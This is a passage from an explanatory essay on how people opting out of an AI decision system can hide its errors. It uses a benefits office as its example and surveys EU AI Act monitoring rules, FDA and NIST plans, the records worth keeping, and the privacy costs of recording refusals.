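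To justify closing the track on grounds of accuracy, the office would need to compare the AI with caseworkers on leavers' claims. At present the AI would get 25% of them wrong, while caseworkers get 10% wrong. If the AI's error rate on unusual records fell below 12.5%, closing the track would no longer increase total errors, but leavers with unusual records would still be worse off unless the rate fell below 10%. The better model in the first table gets 12% of unusual records wrong. If the same people opted out of it, closing the track would cut the office's errors from 574 to 570 but raise errors for the 800 leavers with unusual records from 80 to 96.

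The office should therefore get evidence that the AI is at least as accurate as caseworkers on each kind of record that leavers have. It could use shadow scoring, where that is lawful, or test the AI on the records of leavers who agree to it. If the AI erred on 5% of leavers' unusual records, checking 200 of them would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, enough to show that its error rate was below the caseworkers' 10%. If it erred on 8%, the office would need to check about 700. The sample should consist of decisions made by the current version of the AI and cover several months.

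Even strong evidence that the AI is accurate wouldn't address the concerns of people who opt out for privacy or because they want a person to hear them. If the office does close the human track, it should still allow appeals, continue checking a random sample of decisions, and keep enough caseworkers for a while to reopen the track if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

### What the EU requires

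The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services such as public benefits. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the current rules on monitoring these systems after release. Providers (the companies that develop the systems) must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the systems) or other sources. The article does not require anyone to record opt-outs, refusals or coverage (the share of cases the AI decides).

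The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* says that deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. If someone opts out before the AI runs, those logs will presumably contain nothing about the case. The benefits office would know that 1,200 people had opted out. But the company that built the AI, which has the main duty to analyse its performance, might receive data on only 8,800 claims and calculate an error rate of 5.7%.

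"Relevant data" is broad enough for a provider to include opt-outs, and the European Commission could recommend this in the guidance on monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a template, but providers won't have to use it because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one. The regulation became law in July and is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR.

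It also delayed the rules. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk will apply later, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 72 has little practical effect. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A European benefits office that already uses an AI could have more than three and a half years left to comply.

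### What US agencies are considering

The NIST study draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the obstacles to monitoring AI after release. It imposes no duties, so it doesn't require anyone to record opt-outs, refusals or coverage either. It does find that organisations often know little about who uses their systems. A participant said that knowing whether the users are, say, children or doctors "changes the stakes". An operator without this information will also struggle to tell which people have stopped using its AI.

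The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more specific plans for AI but hasn't completed them. Its draft guidance of January 2025 said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reported. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, so it created no duty to record refusals. That month, the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

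The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patient demographics among the causes of declining AI performance. The mix of patients the AI assesses can change just as much when different patients refuse it as when different patients fall ill. Respondents could discuss refusals when answering the FDA's question about how organisations deal with incomplete data, but the agency did not ask directly about refusals or about the share of patients the AI covers.

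RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes some companies' case for relying on existing quality controls, including customer feedback and complaint handling, instead of a new system. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, but complaints are a weak safeguard when opt-outs can reduce their number by more than they reduce errors.

The FDA's latest proposals could make refusals more important. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that creates no obligations. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA has been reluctant to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, but is now considering whether to do so.

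The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and clinician reviews of a sample of cases. Refusals don't affect a benchmark with a fixed set of cases, but if clinicians review only the AI's actual outputs, they won't see patients who declined it. The more the FDA relies on such reviews instead of tests before sale, the more it needs to know which patients are missing from them. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so the final approach may be quite different.

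American school testing law requires testing 95% of each subgroup, which is closer to a duty to record coverage than any of these rules or proposals for AI.

### Six records worth keeping

An office doesn't have to wait for a regulator. Most of what it needs is already in its files or its queue.

| Record | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| Opt-outs by group, type of record and stage | Overlooking a failure that affects one kind of person |
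| Reasons for opting out, where people choose to give them | Taking a privacy protest for evidence of inaccuracy, or the reverse |
| Waiting times, and requests that people withdrew | Taking a long queue for trust in the AI |
| Results on both tracks, from a random sample of checked decisions | Counting only the errors that people report |
| Complaints and appeals, by track and type of record | Taking silence for success when the people likeliest to complain have left |
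| Who stays each month, with the dates of model updates and new notices | Taking a change in the people for a change in the model |

The office should record the stage at which each person opts out, because the reasons differ by stage. People who opt out when they read the letter are reacting to the idea of an AI or to what they have heard about it. If many leave halfway through the form, the cause may be a question that someone with a foreign employer can't answer. The office should also count people who abandon their claims, since they appear in neither track's results.

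If the office published the totals, as the oversight board's staff recommended for airport face checks, outsiders could notice a pattern that the office had missed or ignored.

### The privacy cost

Some people opt out because they don't want an institution to collect more data about them, and recording their choice adds to that data. The office has to note each request so it can send the claim to a caseworker, but the risk grows if it keeps the note, links it to other information or lets more people see it. A list of names could reach a caseworker who distrusts people who opt out, or be used to train software that learns to count opting out against them. The reasons people give can reveal even more, such as an illness or their immigration history. The office should make giving a reason optional, and ask only after it has decided the claim.

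Recording which group each person belongs to is harder to justify if the groups are defined by something like ethnicity or health. The EU's July amendments allow providers and deployers to use such data to detect bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers and deployers must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The benefits office therefore couldn't send files labelled by ethnicity to its supplier, though it could probably send totals for each group. The amendments explicitly create no duty for deployers to look for bias.

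Totals are enough for most of the six records, but small totals can still identify people. If all four claimants in a category opted out, anyone who knows one of them knows what that person chose. Combining categories or months protects claimants, but it can also hide the pattern the office is looking for. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

The office may be able to avoid collecting the most sensitive data. In the example, opt-out rates by type of record are a clearer warning than rates by group, and they use information already in the file. But an office that doesn't yet know which types of record its AI handles badly may need the group figures to find out.

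The totals are worth keeping because, without them, a 35% error rate among the 200 people with unusual records who stay on the AI track could go unnoticed. Keeping a permanent list of who refused would add little protection, so the office should delete the link between names and choices once it has decided the claims, dealt with any appeals and checked its sample.
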